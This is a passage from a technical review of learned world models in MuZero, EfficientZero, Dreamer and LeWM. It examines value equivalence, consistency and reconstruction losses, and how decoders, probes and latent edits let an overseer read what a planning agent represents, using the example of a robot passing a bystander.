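Grimm and colleagues also proved in 2021 that a simplified version of MuZero's loss limits how far the model can be from proper value equivalence. To measure the distance, start from a state *s* and run the model for *K* steps under policy *π*. Add up the discounted predicted rewards, and finish with the discounted true value of the states reached. The difference between this total and *V*(*π*, *s*) is the error *ε*. If *ε* is zero in every state, the model gives *π* its correct value. The theorem is

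average of *ε*² ≤ *C* · average of *L*′

where *L*′ is the simplified loss and both averages run over the states the agent visits. The proof splits *ε* into the error of the value estimate itself, the error of the value predicted after *K* steps, and the errors in the predicted rewards along the way. The loss already contains a term that limits each of them.

The result needs several assumptions:

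- *L*′ has no policy term, and it uses squared errors where MuZero uses cross-entropy (another measure of error) on Atari.
- The value found by the search equals the network's own value estimate.
- The largest error of the value estimate in any state is less than *g* times its typical error in the states the agent visits, with the same *g* for every estimate.
- The theorem covers one policy, the one the agent is following.

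The assumption about *g* largely rules out the case that would worry an overseer most, where values are accurate in familiar situations but badly wrong in unfamiliar ones.

The constant *C* is also large. It equals *a*(*a* + *K* + 2), where *a* = *γ*ᴷ(*g* + *γ*ⁿ) / (1 − *γ*ⁿ) and *n* is the number of real rewards in the value target. With *γ* = 0.997, *K* = 5, *n* = 10 and *g* close to 1, its most favourable value, *a* is about 66 and *C* about 4,800. An average loss of 0.01 would then guarantee only that the average squared error is below 48. In games with an element of chance, the loss can't approach zero, because individual results vary around their average. The theorem explains why reducing MuZero's loss pushes the model towards proper value equivalence, but experiments are needed to measure how close a trained network has come.

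The guarantee about optimal plans requires correct values for all deterministic policies, but this theorem covers only one. Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by storing earlier versions of the agent's policy and training the model to predict those policies' values too. This gave a small but significant improvement in the median score across the 57 Atari games after 500 million frames. It also limits what the model can leave out, because states that are interchangeable under the current policy may have different values under an earlier one.

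### Two routes, one past a bystander

Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel along either of two corridors. Each route takes three moves, and the robot receives a reward of 10 on the third. A person is standing in the right-hand corridor, and if the robot goes that way, it passes very close to them without touching them. The reward doesn't depend on people.

After the first move, the robot has two moves left in either corridor. With MuZero's Atari discount, the value is 0 + 0.997 × 10 = 9.97 in both. The next rewards are the same, and the best next action is to go forward in both. If the searches from the two corridors also give the same visit counts, every target in MuZero's loss is identical, and the network can use one latent state for both.

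Proper value equivalence permits this too. Suppose the state has two parts: *x*, the number of moves left, and *y*, whether a person is nearby. Grimm and colleagues show that if the value of every policy in the set depends only on *x*, the model may treat *y* in any way. They give the background of an image as an example of such a part.

Once the network has merged the two situations, no decoder can separate them. A decoder is a function, so it gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. It could draw the empty corridor, the corridor with the person or a blend of the two, but it would draw the same picture in both cases. If the robot used the right-hand corridor in 30% of the training runs, the best guess would be that nobody is there, which would be wrong whenever somebody was there. A larger decoder or more training data wouldn't help. A probe has the same limitation.

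The search tree still records whether the first action was left or right, so an overseer who already knows where the person is standing can tell which plan passes them. But an overseer who relies on the model to predict where people will be cannot get that information from the merged state.

If the example changed slightly, the model could no longer merge the two corridors without error. If the person slowed the robot down by one move, the value on the right would be 9.94 instead of 9.97, and merging the corridors would slightly increase the loss. Merging would also cause errors if the model had to evaluate a policy that stops whenever a person is near, because the robot would stop in only one corridor and the two would have different values.

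The loss allows the merger but doesn't require it, because a network that records the person can predict rewards, values and policies exactly as well as one that doesn't. The penalty on large weights and the limited size of the network may favour the simpler representation. But the camera image at the root shows the person, and the network may keep this detail because no term penalises it. An overseer therefore can't determine from the mathematics alone whether a particular network represents the person.

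### Latent consistency: EfficientZero

A designer who wants the latent state to hold more can add a term to the loss. The best-known addition to MuZero is in EfficientZero, which Ye, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021). They wanted faster learning rather than readable states. They attributed MuZero's poor performance with little data partly to weak training targets: rewards are often rare, value targets are noisy, and policy targets come from searches that use the same half-trained model.

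An added *consistency loss* compares the latent state predicted by the dynamics function with the representation function's encoding of the screen that actually appeared. It pulls the prediction towards the encoding, after both have passed through a further small network, and does so for five steps ahead. Training treats the encoding as a fixed target when adjusting the weights. With this loss, each step supplies hundreds or thousands of target numbers instead of about 20.

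This ties the predicted states to the encoded ones, but not to the observations. The dynamics function now has to predict the person in the corridor, but only if the representation function records them. If it doesn't, the two latent states can match perfectly without that information. Even an encoder that gave every screen the same vector would satisfy the consistency loss on its own. The reward, value and policy terms prevent this, since a constant vector isn't enough to predict rewards, values and policies.

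EfficientZero made two other changes. First, the network predicts the total reward over a stretch of steps instead of the reward at each one. In *Pong*, for example, it is easy to predict that a player who stays still will miss the ball but hard to predict the exact frame. Second, Ye and colleagues used new searches to recompute the value targets for old games, because those games came from an outdated policy. They tested all three changes together on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play in each, and then removed the changes one at a time. The scores below use the same scale as MuZero's 2019 Atari results.

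| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 56 | 23 |
| EfficientZero | 194 | 109 |
| Without the consistency loss | 88 | 34 |
| Without the total-reward prediction | 148 | 55 |
| Without the recomputed value targets | 147 | 84 |

The consistency loss made the largest difference. Ye and colleagues then froze the trained networks and used a decoder to redraw the screen from latent states. The decoder redrew the current screen well with or without the consistency loss, but it could redraw the basic contents of predicted screens only if the network had trained with that loss. The loss therefore matters most below the root of the search tree, where an overseer would want to see what the program expects to happen. Ye and colleagues attribute the failures to a shift between the latent states that the representation and dynamics functions produce. If so, the predicted states may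 still contain the information in a form that the decoder can't use.

This loss adds a modest amount of computation to training, which must encode the later screens and run the extra network, but it doesn't slow the search. The loss doesn't always help, and Ye and colleagues mention earlier work in which a similar one had mixed effects on two simple tasks. The approach has spread beyond Atari. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which presents a software platform for comparing learned models, describes the same matching of predicted and encoded states in TD-MPC2.

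### Reconstructing the observation

Dreamer's decoder, *D*, puts the observation itself into the loss, through an error such as

‖*D*(*s*) − *o*‖²

where *s* is the latent state and *o* the observation it should reproduce. Two corridors that look different now need different latent states, since one vector can't produce two pictures. Of all these losses, reconstruction comes closest to a guarantee that a person could look at the state.

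Pixel error depends on how much of the image something fills and how sharply it stands out, which can have little to do with its importance. If a person covers 200 of the 9,216 pixels in a small camera image, or about 2%, leaving them out may add less to the error than getting the texture of the walls slightly wrong.

The main objection to reconstruction has been that it makes models devote most of their capacity to detail that may be irrelevant. Schrittwieser and colleagues made this argument in 2019 and pointed out that such models trailed model-free agents on Atari. The argument about capacity still applies, but the Atari results have improved. By 2021, Ye and colleagues listed DreamerV2 alongside MuZero as better than humans at Atari, although both needed a lot of data.

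Generating images takes much more computation during planning than during training. Dreamer can avoid this by predicting futures entirely in latent states, without running its decoder. *Representation World Model* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts compact models like this with recent video-generating models such as Genie and Cosmos. Planning with those models means generating images for every candidate plan, including the ones the agent rejects, though an overseer could then watch a video of each option.

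### Predicting latent states without rewards

Much of the work in 2026 leaves out both the rewards and the pictures. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder turns each observation into a latent state, and a predictor learns to forecast the next latent state from the current one and the action. *LeWorldModel* (2026) introduced a small model of this kind, LeWM, which learns from recorded camera images and actions. *stable-worldmodel* gives its loss as

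*L* = ‖*ẑ* − *z*‖² + *λ* · SIGReg(*Z*)

where *ẑ* is the predicted latent state, *z* is the encoding of what really came next, *Z* is a batch of encoded states and *λ* sets the weight of the second term. In practice, according to *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models* (2026), the predictor uses a short window of earlier states and actions instead of only the latest pair.

Training on prediction error alone would be useless, because an encoder could make the error zero by giving every image the same vector, a failure called *collapse*. In EfficientZero, MuZero's other loss terms prevent this. LeWM has no such terms, so it needs SIGReg, which projects a batch of vectors onto many directions and measures how far their distribution is from a Gaussian, or bell curve, with equal spread in every direction. A collapsed batch has no spread, so it gets a high penalty.

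Together, the two terms favour features that vary between observations and that the predictor can forecast. A person standing still in a corridor meets both conditions, so LeWM's training, unlike MuZero's, favours encoding the person even though no reward depends on it. How strongly it does so depends on the recordings. If people appear in three out of ten thousand recordings, they add almost nothing to the spread, and the network can fill its latent state with features that vary more.

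*LeWorldModel* lists several limitations. Planning works only over short horizons. The recordings must include the actions and cover enough of what can happen. SIGReg works less well in very simple environments with little variety, where it is harder to spread the latent states over many dimensions.

Removing rewards also removes the learned value, so the search has no estimate of how good a predicted state is. Like LaLa-World, LeWM instead looks for actions whose predicted final state is closest to the encoded picture of a goal. You, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, found that this approach can fail on a very easy task, moving a dot from one room to another through a doorway. LeWM reached 91% of goals 25 steps away but only 27% of those 75 steps away.

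The latent states had kept the dot's position, but the straight-line distance between latent states matched the real distance to the goal only within about 12 pixels. Further away, some places appeared closer to the goal than they were, and the search got stuck there. You et al. replaced the straight line with the shortest path through a network of latent states from the training data, which raised success at 75 steps to 94.6% without retraining. The new distance also did better when a perfect simulator replaced LeWM's predictor, so the improvement didn't come only from compensating for bad predictions. A latent state can therefore contain information in a form that the program's own planner doesn't use correctly.

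You et al. list more than a dozen other attempts to improve LeWM's planning. Some retrain the encoder so that distances reflect progress, for example by shaping the latent states with a value function. Others leave the encoder alone and train a separate measure of progress, such as a learned value, or give the search intermediate goals. For an overseer, the important difference is whether the encoder changes. Retraining it for a task can again push it to drop information the task doesn't need, whereas adding a measure to a frozen model leaves the information in the latent state unchanged.

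Yuan and colleagues object to LeWM's loss on other grounds. They argue that prediction preserves details irrelevant to action, and that a fixed Gaussian shape may become restrictive with larger and more varied data. Their program instead encodes the start and end of a recorded stretch, draws a straight line between the two latent states, and trains a network to recover the recorded actions from neighbouring points on the line. The encoder can't collapse, because the network would then have to produce different actions from identical latent states. It has to keep whatever is needed to tell which action was taken. Training would favour keeping information about the person in the corridor only if the robot steers around people in the recordings rather than driving straight past them.

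This method succeeded 98% of the time on average across four simulated tasks. The published figure for LeWM is 86%, but Yuan and colleagues warn that the published figures don't come from matched experiments. The method also needs no search, because the program draws the line from the current state to the goal and reads the actions off it. An overseer therefore has no rejected options to examine.

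## What decoding and probing the latent states has shown

MuZero's loss allows the network to drop some details but doesn't force it to, so only experiments can show what a trained network has kept. Researchers have plotted latent states to see how they are arranged and trained decoders to turn them back into boards and screens. They have also trained probes, small models that try to read one fact, such as the speed of a cart, from frozen latent states.

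In a search tree, only the root is an *encoded* state, the output of the representation function. Every other node holds a *predicted* state, the output of the dynamics function. An overseer who wants to know the program's predictions has to read the predicted states, which have turned out to be harder to read than encoded states.

### Encoded states

In *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues plotted MuZero's latent states for MountainCar, which they chose because it is simple enough to visualize. In MountainCar, a car in a valley must build up momentum to reach the top of the hill on the right. Its position and velocity fully describe the situation. De Vries and colleagues trained a MuZero with a four-number latent state, encoded every combination of position and velocity, and plotted the results with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions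 in which a set of vectors varies most. In a shorter account of the project, de Vries and Voskuil report that three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation, so a three-dimensional plot loses little.

Before training, nearly all situations fell in the same small region. By the end of training, they had spread out into a curved sheet, stretched in some places and compressed in others, with the original grid of positions and velocities still recognisable. MuZero had largely recovered the true state, although its loss had no term for doing so. But in MountainCar both position and velocity affect how soon the car can reach the top, so a network has to keep both to predict values well. Because the task has no irrelevant details, the experiment couldn't show whether MuZero drops them.

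The layout of the sheet followed value. Two cars can have almost the same position and velocity, but one has just enough momentum to get up the hill and the other will roll back. MuZero placed such pairs far apart. De Vries and colleagues interpret this as grouping states by how easily the car can get from one to another. In MountainCar, that is hard to distinguish from grouping by value, since there is one starting region and one goal, and states that are easy to move between also have similar values. Part of the sheet's shape comes from MuZero's code, which rescales every latent state so that its lowest number is 0 and its highest is 1, leaving only two of the four numbers free to vary.

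Unlike a four-number state, a state with thousands of numbers is hard to plot, so Guei, Ju and colleagues used decoders to study larger games in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024). They trained a separate MuZero for each of five games: Go on a 9 × 9 board, Gomoku (five in a row) on a 15 × 15 board, and the Atari games *Breakout*, *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Pong*. The networks were small. Those for the board games had 3 blocks of layers and trained with 16 simulations per move, far fewer of both than in DeepMind's version. Each decoder used roughly the layers of the representation function in reverse order. In the board games it had to reproduce everything the network received, which for Go means the stones of the last eight turns and whose turn it is, while in the Atari games it had to reproduce only the current screen.

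| Game | Strength with decoder | Strength without | Picture from an encoded state | Picture after unrolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 1,089 | 1,000 | Stones accurate | Clear for a few steps, blurry by 20 |
| Gomoku | 1,049 | 1,000 | Mostly accurate, some blurry extra stones | Clear for a few steps, blurry by 20 |
| *Breakout* | 359 | 383 | Ball missing | Score, paddle and bricks can blur |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 4,529 | 3,733 | Moving objects unclear | Score, Pac-Man and ghosts can blur |
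| *Pong* | 19.7 | 20.1 | Ball blurry | Score and ball can blur |

The Atari figures are average game scores. Those for Go and Gomoku are Elo ratings from 200 games against the version without a decoder, whose rating Guei and colleagues set at 1,000. A lead of 89 points means an expected score of about 62%, and a lead of 49 means about 57%. These leads are probably not evidence that a decoder helps, because when Guei and colleagues trained further Go networks with other decoder settings, the ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend. The comparison does suggest that adding a decoder reduces playing strength little, if at all. Guei and colleagues note that Hamrick and colleagues (2020) had found the same in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*.

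The pictures in the table come from situations like those late in training. Guei and colleagues also gave the finished networks situations from the start of training, when the agent played badly and reached positions that it later avoided. The decoded boards contained blurry stones that weren't on the real boards, and bricks, ghosts and the ball blurred or disappeared from the decoded Atari screens. Decoding was least reliable where the agent had little recent experience, which is where an overseer would most want to check how the program represents a situation.

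An Atari decoder that draws one screen also leaves out motion. A perfect picture of *Pong* would show where the ball is but not which way it is going, and the player needs both. Probes can test directly whether a latent state encodes motion. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) reports such tests for DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, but not for MuZero. Of the three, TD-MPC2 is the most similar to MuZero because it learns from rewards and values, has no decoder and plans with its model when it acts.

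Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used three simulated tasks with simple, known physics: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole by moving the cart it is attached to (CartPole), and bringing the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher). For each program and task, they trained four networks on camera images and four on the exact numbers from the simulator, 72 networks in all. The probes were small networks with two hidden layers, tested on episodes they hadn't trained on. To put the errors on one scale, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider divided each by the error of a control network trained on shuffled answers, so an error of 100% means the probe did no better than the control.

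Position errors were between 0 and 7% in most conditions, and it made little difference whether the network had learned from images or exact numbers. Velocity errors ranged from 3 to 22%, and were much larger for the networks that learned from images. This is probably because a single image shows the angle of a pole but not how fast it is turning, so the network has to work out the speed from several images. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider checked this in CartPole. With three images as input, the velocity error was about 11% for TD-MPC2 and 10% for LeWM. With one image, the errors rose to about 130% for both. When they also supplied the true velocities, the errors fell to between 1 and 2%.

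### Predicted states

De Vries and colleagues compared encoded and predicted states along one successful drive up the hill. They first encoded every real observation from the drive. They then encoded only the first observation and predicted the later states by repeatedly applying the dynamics function with the same actions. The predicted states left the path of the encoded ones and seemed to occupy a completely different region of the latent space. This happened repeatedly in different experiments. MuZero's loss does not prevent it, because no term compares encoded states with predicted ones.

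The values along the two paths stayed similar, as de Vries and Voskuil point out, so the drift doesn't mean that the predictions were wrong. In a further test, de Vries and colleagues "blindfolded" the agent, giving it a real observation only once every so many steps and leaving it to rely on its own predictions in between. All versions still solved MountainCar with one observation every 10 steps, although the model had been unrolled for only three steps in training. One version, which had an extra loss to keep the two paths together, solved it with one observation every 200 steps, the maximum length of an episode. Each version was run only once in this test. Even so, a network can represent the same situation with different vectors depending on whether it is observed or predicted, and still act well on both.

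A probe or decoder trained on encoded states may therefore fail on the predicted states in the search tree. This is consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that their decoder failed on predicted screens when EfficientZero was trained without its consistency loss. The extra loss that helped the blindfolded agent is also a consistency loss. De Vries and colleagues tried a decoder loss as well. Both losses brought the encoded and predicted paths closer together, the consistency loss more so, and both sped up learning in MountainCar. Neither helped in their version of CartPole, which MuZero solved about 75% of the time. AlphaZero, which has an exact model, solved it every time.

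Guei and colleagues trained their decoders on encoded states and on states predicted up to five steps ahead, then tested them much further ahead. They unrolled the model from the first move of a game to the last, decoded every state, and used PCA to plot the decoded observations next to the real ones. In Go and Gomoku, the two paths stayed close together to the end of the game, despite mistakes in individual pictures. In the Atari games, they stayed together only when the model started each unrolling from a real screen five steps earlier. Averaged over 500 games for each type of game, errors generally grew with unrolling, but more slowly in the board games. The growth wasn't always steady. In *Breakout* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, for example, the errors levelled off after about 100 steps.

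Guei and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of game to how complicated the observations look, but how fully the actions determine what happens next may matter as much. When they unrolled a board game, they gave the dynamics function both players' real moves, which determine the board completely. In Gomoku, the network only has to add a stone at the given position. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the actions specify only where the player steers, so the network has to predict the ghosts' movements itself. A game with simple pictures and unpredictable opponents, or the reverse, would help to separate the two explanations.

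The work on DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM puts a number on the gap between predicted and encoded states. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call it *latent rollout consistency*, or LRC. They recorded 1,000 episodes of mostly random movement in each task. For every episode, they encoded the first observations, unrolled the model for *H* steps with the recorded actions, and compared the prediction with the encoding of what really happened:

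LRC(*H*) = 1 − Σ‖*z* − *ẑ*‖² / Σ‖*z* − *z̄*‖²

Here *z* is the encoded state after *H* steps, *ẑ* is the predicted state, *z̄* is the average of *z* over all episodes, and the sums run over the episodes. A perfect prediction gives 1, or 100%. Always predicting the average gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative number.

Suppose the latent state is a single number and four episodes end at 1, 3, 5 and 7. The average is 4, so the lower sum is 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. If the model predicts 2, 3, 5 and 6, the upper sum is 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2, and LRC is 1 − 2/20, or 90%. If it predicts 7, 5, 3 and 1, the upper sum is 80 and LRC is −300%.

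In CartPole, networks that learned from exact numbers predicted well, with an LRC after 10 steps of 95% for DreamerV3, 97% for TD-MPC2 and 100% for LeWM. When they learned from images, LRC fell to 64% for DreamerV3 and 30% for TD-MPC2, but was still 97% for LeWM. Across the three tasks, predictions from images worsened faster, approaching the accuracy of assuming that nothing moves.

High reward didn't require accurate predictions. One version of TD-MPC2, which received single images and the true velocities, scored 865 in CartPole, close to the 878 it scored with exact numbers, even though its LRC fell from 80% after 10 steps to 5% after 30. Accurate short-term predictions didn't guarantee high reward either. LeWM with three images had an LRC of 97% after 10 steps but scored only 151, compared with 757 when it learned from exact numbers. Swinging up the pole takes coordinated actions over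 more than 30 steps, so a model that is accurate for only a short time may be of little use for planning the whole movement.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider write in their abstract that none of the models they studied solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. Their results support this only for the networks that learned from images. Given exact numbers instead of images, LeWM solved CartPole with an LRC of 99.9% after 30 steps. DreamerV3's high reward despite poor predictions is less surprising than it sounds, because it acts without searching, so an error 30 steps into a rollout can't affect its choice of action. TD-MPC2 is the more important case because it does plan with its predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that its policy and value networks may make up for errors in its dynamics.

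Differences in training data may explain some of LeWM's advantage. The test episodes consisted of mostly random movement, and half of LeWM's training data came from the same kind of movement, while TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 learned from their own, increasingly skilful behaviour. But this can't explain most of the difference between learning from images and learning from exact numbers, since the versions of TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 that learned from exact numbers did well on the same episodes.

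A low LRC would be harder to interpret for MuZero than for TD-MPC2 or LeWM. LRC counts any difference between the predicted and encoded vectors as an error, even if both represent the same situation. TD-MPC2 and LeWM are trained to make their predictions match the encodings, so a low score means they failed at something they were trained to do. MuZero is not trained to do this, and de Vries and colleagues' agent would probably have scored badly even while driving up the hill without trouble. A high LRC would not be enough for an overseer either. If the delivery robot's network has merged the two corridors, its predictions could match its encodings perfectly because the person is missing from both.

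Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore add a second condition to their definition of a faithful model. Besides predicting what the encoder will produce, the model must give different latent states to situations that differ. They check this by decoding facts about the situation from the latent states. By design, value equivalence lets a model give different situations the same latent state, so MuZero could meet its training objective perfectly and still not be faithful by this definition.

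### A decoded search tree

Guei and colleagues also decoded a Gomoku search tree, which is the closest any of these studies comes to letting a person read MuZero's plans as they would read a chess engine's. For each of ten nodes, they showed the true board after the moves leading to the node beside the board decoded from the node's latent state.

Five of the nodes were legal positions, and their pictures were accurate. The other five could not occur in a real game. In one, the search had placed a stone on an occupied point. In another, White completed a row of five after Black had won. The pictures of all five were blurred, which Guei and colleagues take as a sign that the network is unfamiliar with these positions. The values at the nodes after Black's win still favoured Black, even though the pictures were blurred.

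In Gomoku, a rule checker can find illegal moves without a decoder. The blurring would be more useful in a domain where nobody can write down the rules, because it could warn that the search has moved into situations the model doesn't represent well. It is unknown whether this warning would be reliable, since Guei and colleagues showed the blurring in one tree and didn't count how often legal positions blur or illegal ones stay sharp. Blurring also increases with the number of unrolled steps and in positions the agent rarely meets, so the cause can't be identified from a blurred picture alone.

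A sharp picture of the wrong future would be more misleading than a blurred one, because the image quality would not reveal the error. Guei and colleagues found errors close to this in Go when they reduced the weight of the decoder loss. The decoded boards were still clear, but some stones were misplaced in a *ko*, a position where two players could capture single stones back and forth forever if the rules didn't forbid it. One stone in a ko decides which moves are legal, but a person glancing at an otherwise correct board could easily miss the error.

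### A decoder can change the states it reads

There are two ways to train a decoder. A researcher can train the agent first, freeze it, and then teach the decoder to read the finished latent states. Or the researcher can train both together, as Guei and colleagues did, by adding the decoder's errors to the agent's loss:

*L* = *L*(MuZero) + *λ*₁ · *L*(decoder) + *λ*₂ · *L*(consistency)

Guei and colleagues set the decoder's weight *λ*₁ to 1 in the board games and 25 in the Atari games, and used a consistency loss like EfficientZero's only in the Atari games. With a joint loss, training can make the decoded pictures more accurate either by improving the decoder or by changing the representation and dynamics functions so that the latent states are easier to decode. Researchers can rule out the second possibility by preventing the decoder's errors from adjusting the rest of the network, but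 Guei and colleagues describe no such step. De Vries and colleagues' results indicate that a decoder loss does change the latent states, since adding one moved the predicted states closer to the encoded ones.

The clear boards from Go and Gomoku therefore show that a MuZero can have readable latent states and play as well as before, but not that an ordinary MuZero has such states. Similar playing strength isn't enough to conclude that, because a model can drop a detail without playing worse.

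In *Breakout*, Guei and colleagues found that the decoded pictures were mostly wrong with a decoder weight of 15 or less and much better with 25 or more. The stronger loss may have forced the network to keep more of the screen. But a higher weight also makes the decoder itself learn faster, so the networks trained with lower weights may have held the same information. The tests don't show which explanation is right. Finding out would require freezing each network and training a new decoder on it for equally long.

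Ye and colleagues' experiment with EfficientZero came closer to the clean test because they froze the networks before training the decoder. Their results suggest that when MuZero is trained without extra losses, the root of its search tree may be readable in Atari games, but the rest much less so.

Joint training has an advantage when the aim is to build a system that people can oversee, rather than to study an existing one, because the developer wants the states to become more readable. The drawbacks in Guei and colleagues' games were moderate. High decoder weights sometimes caused sudden jumps in the loss that damaged both play and the decoded pictures, so the researchers limited the size of each training update. Someone who receives a finished MuZero from another company would have to retrain it to use this method.

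A decoder's pictures can contain things that aren't in the latent state, however the decoder was trained. If a maze always looks the same, a decoder can store the walls in its own weights and draw them for any latent state it receives. A sharp maze in a decoded *Ms. Pac-Man* frame is therefore weak evidence about the latent state. The ghosts are a better test because they move.

A decoded image can also mislead by leaving out an object. The *Breakout* decoder omitted the ball even when it worked from the current screen, yet the agent scored 359, and it is hard to see how it could hit the ball so often without representing its position. The decoder may have omitted the ball because it covers so few pixels, and a probe trained only to find the ball might succeed. But a probe detects only what its designer chose to look for, and training it requires examples with known answers. People in a corridor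 would therefore go undetected unless someone had thought to train a probe to find them.

### Accurate probes, inaccurate predictions

A probe that reads only encoded states can be perfectly accurate and still miss a serious fault in the transitions between them. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrated this with a program that planned CartPole by trying 50 random action sequences at each decision. It used the true simulator instead of a learned model, and they added increasing amounts of random noise to the simulator. The state at the start of each plan was exact, so a probe could read position and velocity from it without error at every noise level. But as the noise increased, the predictions that followed became less accurate, and the reward fell along with LRC.

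In a second version, they kept the transitions exact and added the noise to the encoder. LRC could then collapse while the reward stayed high, because small errors in the starting state grew over the 30 steps that LRC measures. LRC can therefore raise a false alarm about a program that still plays well. Using both measures with the reward reduces the risk of either mistake. Another useful check is to apply the probes to predicted states and compare the readings with what really happens. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did this for learned models trained on CartPole images, the predicted motion diverged from the real motion within 30 steps in all three programs.

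A further experiment suggests how low probe error must be for LeWM to solve a task. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave LeWM CartPole's exact state values, scrambled by a fixed transformation that loses no information. With one layer of scrambling, the probes' position error was about 0.5%, and LeWM solved the task. With two layers, the error was above 1.5%, and LeWM failed. It also failed with ordinary images, where the position error was only slightly above 1%, which would look excellent in most reports. Velocity errors also differed between these conditions, so position may not be the only cause.

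Probes can also become part of the planner. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider got higher rewards from LeWM when they decoded each predicted state into physical quantities and used those quantities, instead of the latent states, to measure the distance to the goal. This is useful for oversight because a person can read and change a goal expressed as positions, angles and speeds. The method depends on the probe staying accurate in the situations that the search explores, and a search for the lowest distance may favour situations in which the probe is wrong.

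### Whether the search uses what a probe finds

A probe might be able to read from MuZero's latent state that a person is standing in a corridor, even if the policy and value functions don't use that information. Probe results therefore don't establish why the program chose an action. To find out, an experimenter has to change the information in the latent state, keep everything else the same, and see whether the choice changes.

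Researchers have also edited the internal states of other networks. *Othello-GPT* is a small network of the type used for language models, trained on moves from the board game Othello. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes experiments that altered the network's internal record of the board, so that it predicted the next move as if the position were different. The edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they seemed to have no effect on the predicted move, so the effect of an edit may depend on the layer where it is made.

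The experiment closest to MuZero's case is by Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. They trained a small network, with a latent state of 192 numbers, to predict how two round objects move and collide in a closed arena. They then tried to change one object's velocity with a single edit to the latent state, and had the network predict the next 12 steps without further observations or corrections. If the edit worked, the predictions would follow the path the object would have taken at the new velocity.

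Edits along only four directions in the 192-dimensional latent space were enough to change one component of an object's velocity. The method also passed the replication test that Liu and Chen had set in advance, which required success in two out of three newly trained networks. The effect of an edit spread quickly to the rest of the latent state, so the four directions are a way to introduce the change, not where the network stores velocity. Edits to an object's position failed the checks for unwanted side effects, although positions were easier to decode than velocities in Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's networks. The networks differ, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that the properties easiest to decode are also the easiest to change.

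Liu and Chen's network had an advantage over MuZero because its training included examples in which an object's velocity suddenly changed. It also only made predictions and did not have to choose actions. Liu and Chen mention related work by Zhang, who changed the predictions of two reinforcement learning world models by shifting their latent states.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that alters MuZero's latent states and measures the effect on the chosen move, although a small study could easily have gone unnoticed. Conclusions about these states therefore rest on what people can decode from them, without evidence of which parts the search uses.

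The experiment would be fairly easy to do, because MuZero's search is written in code. In a Gomoku position where Black has four stones in a row and White has to block, an experimenter could shift the latent state at the root until the decoder shows one of the four stones missing, and then run the search as usual. If the search depends on that stone, the visit counts should move away from the blocking move, much as they do when the experimenter removes the stone from the real board and encodes the new position. Random shifts of the same size would serve as a control, since the visit counts might change only because the edit produced a latent state unlike any that occurred in training.

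## How errors in the learned model affect the search

An overseer with a copy of the game can check some of MuZero's predictions without interpreting its latent states. The overseer plays a sequence of actions from the search tree in the game and compares the predicted rewards and values with the actual results.

The tree is an exact record of the calculation. Rerunning the code with the same network and random numbers would produce the same visit counts and the same move. But someone who asks why an agent turned left usually wants to know what made left better than right. The tree shows this only if its predictions are roughly true and different predictions would have led to a different move. Whether trained MuZero agents meet these conditions depends heavily on the game.

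### Which predictions go wrong

He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on CartPole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on *Breakout*, although their appendix lists only ten random seeds for *Breakout*. In this version of CartPole, the pole starts upright and the agent must keep it from falling. In Lunar Lander, the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it. None of the three games involves chance, and MuZero was designed for such environments.

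To measure the model's errors, He and colleagues started from a real state, chose a series of actions, and compared the rewards *r* that the game gave with the rewards *r̂* that the model predicted:

error = | (*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + …) − (*r̂*₁ + *γr̂*₂ + …) |

CartPole gives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. If the pole falls after six steps of a ten-step path but the model predicts a reward for all ten, the error is about 4. The measure leaves out the learned value at the end of the path, so it tests only the representation and dynamics functions.

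For actions that MuZero itself would take, the errors were close to zero over the first steps and grew steadily with the horizon. He and colleagues measured errors only up to the number of steps that the model unrolls in training, which was ten in CartPole and Lunar Lander and five in *Breakout*, so the growth began well within the range that training covers. Value equivalence requires correct values at every horizon, so these models weren't value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their training data.

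He and colleagues then tested every possible series of eight actions in CartPole, and every series of four in the other two games, and sorted them by how likely the agent was to take them. In all three games, the less likely a series was, the larger the model's error. The pattern seemed to become clearer with training, possibly because a more skilled agent varies its actions less. These errors are a problem for anyone who reads the tree to learn why the agent rejected an option, because the explanation depends on predictions about actions the agent rarely takes.

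The model was also less accurate for policies better than the agent's own. He et al. saved each agent at several points in training and used the model from one point to evaluate the policy from another. Every model was most accurate for the policy from the same point. In CartPole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, stronger policies. If a model doesn't predict high rewards for a better way of playing, searching deeper in that model won't find it. The effect was weaker in *Breakout*, perhaps because five steps are too few for different policies to earn different rewards. Over 50 steps, the errors in all three games were much larger.

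### Searching without the policy prior

Wrong predictions harm play only if the search acts on them. To test how far the search could rely on the model alone, He and colleagues replaced the policy prior with equal probabilities for all actions. They also replaced the learned value at each leaf with the sum of predicted rewards from random moves played inside the model. They limited these rollouts to 16 steps in CartPole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in *Breakout*. For comparison, they ran the same searches with the real game in place of the model.

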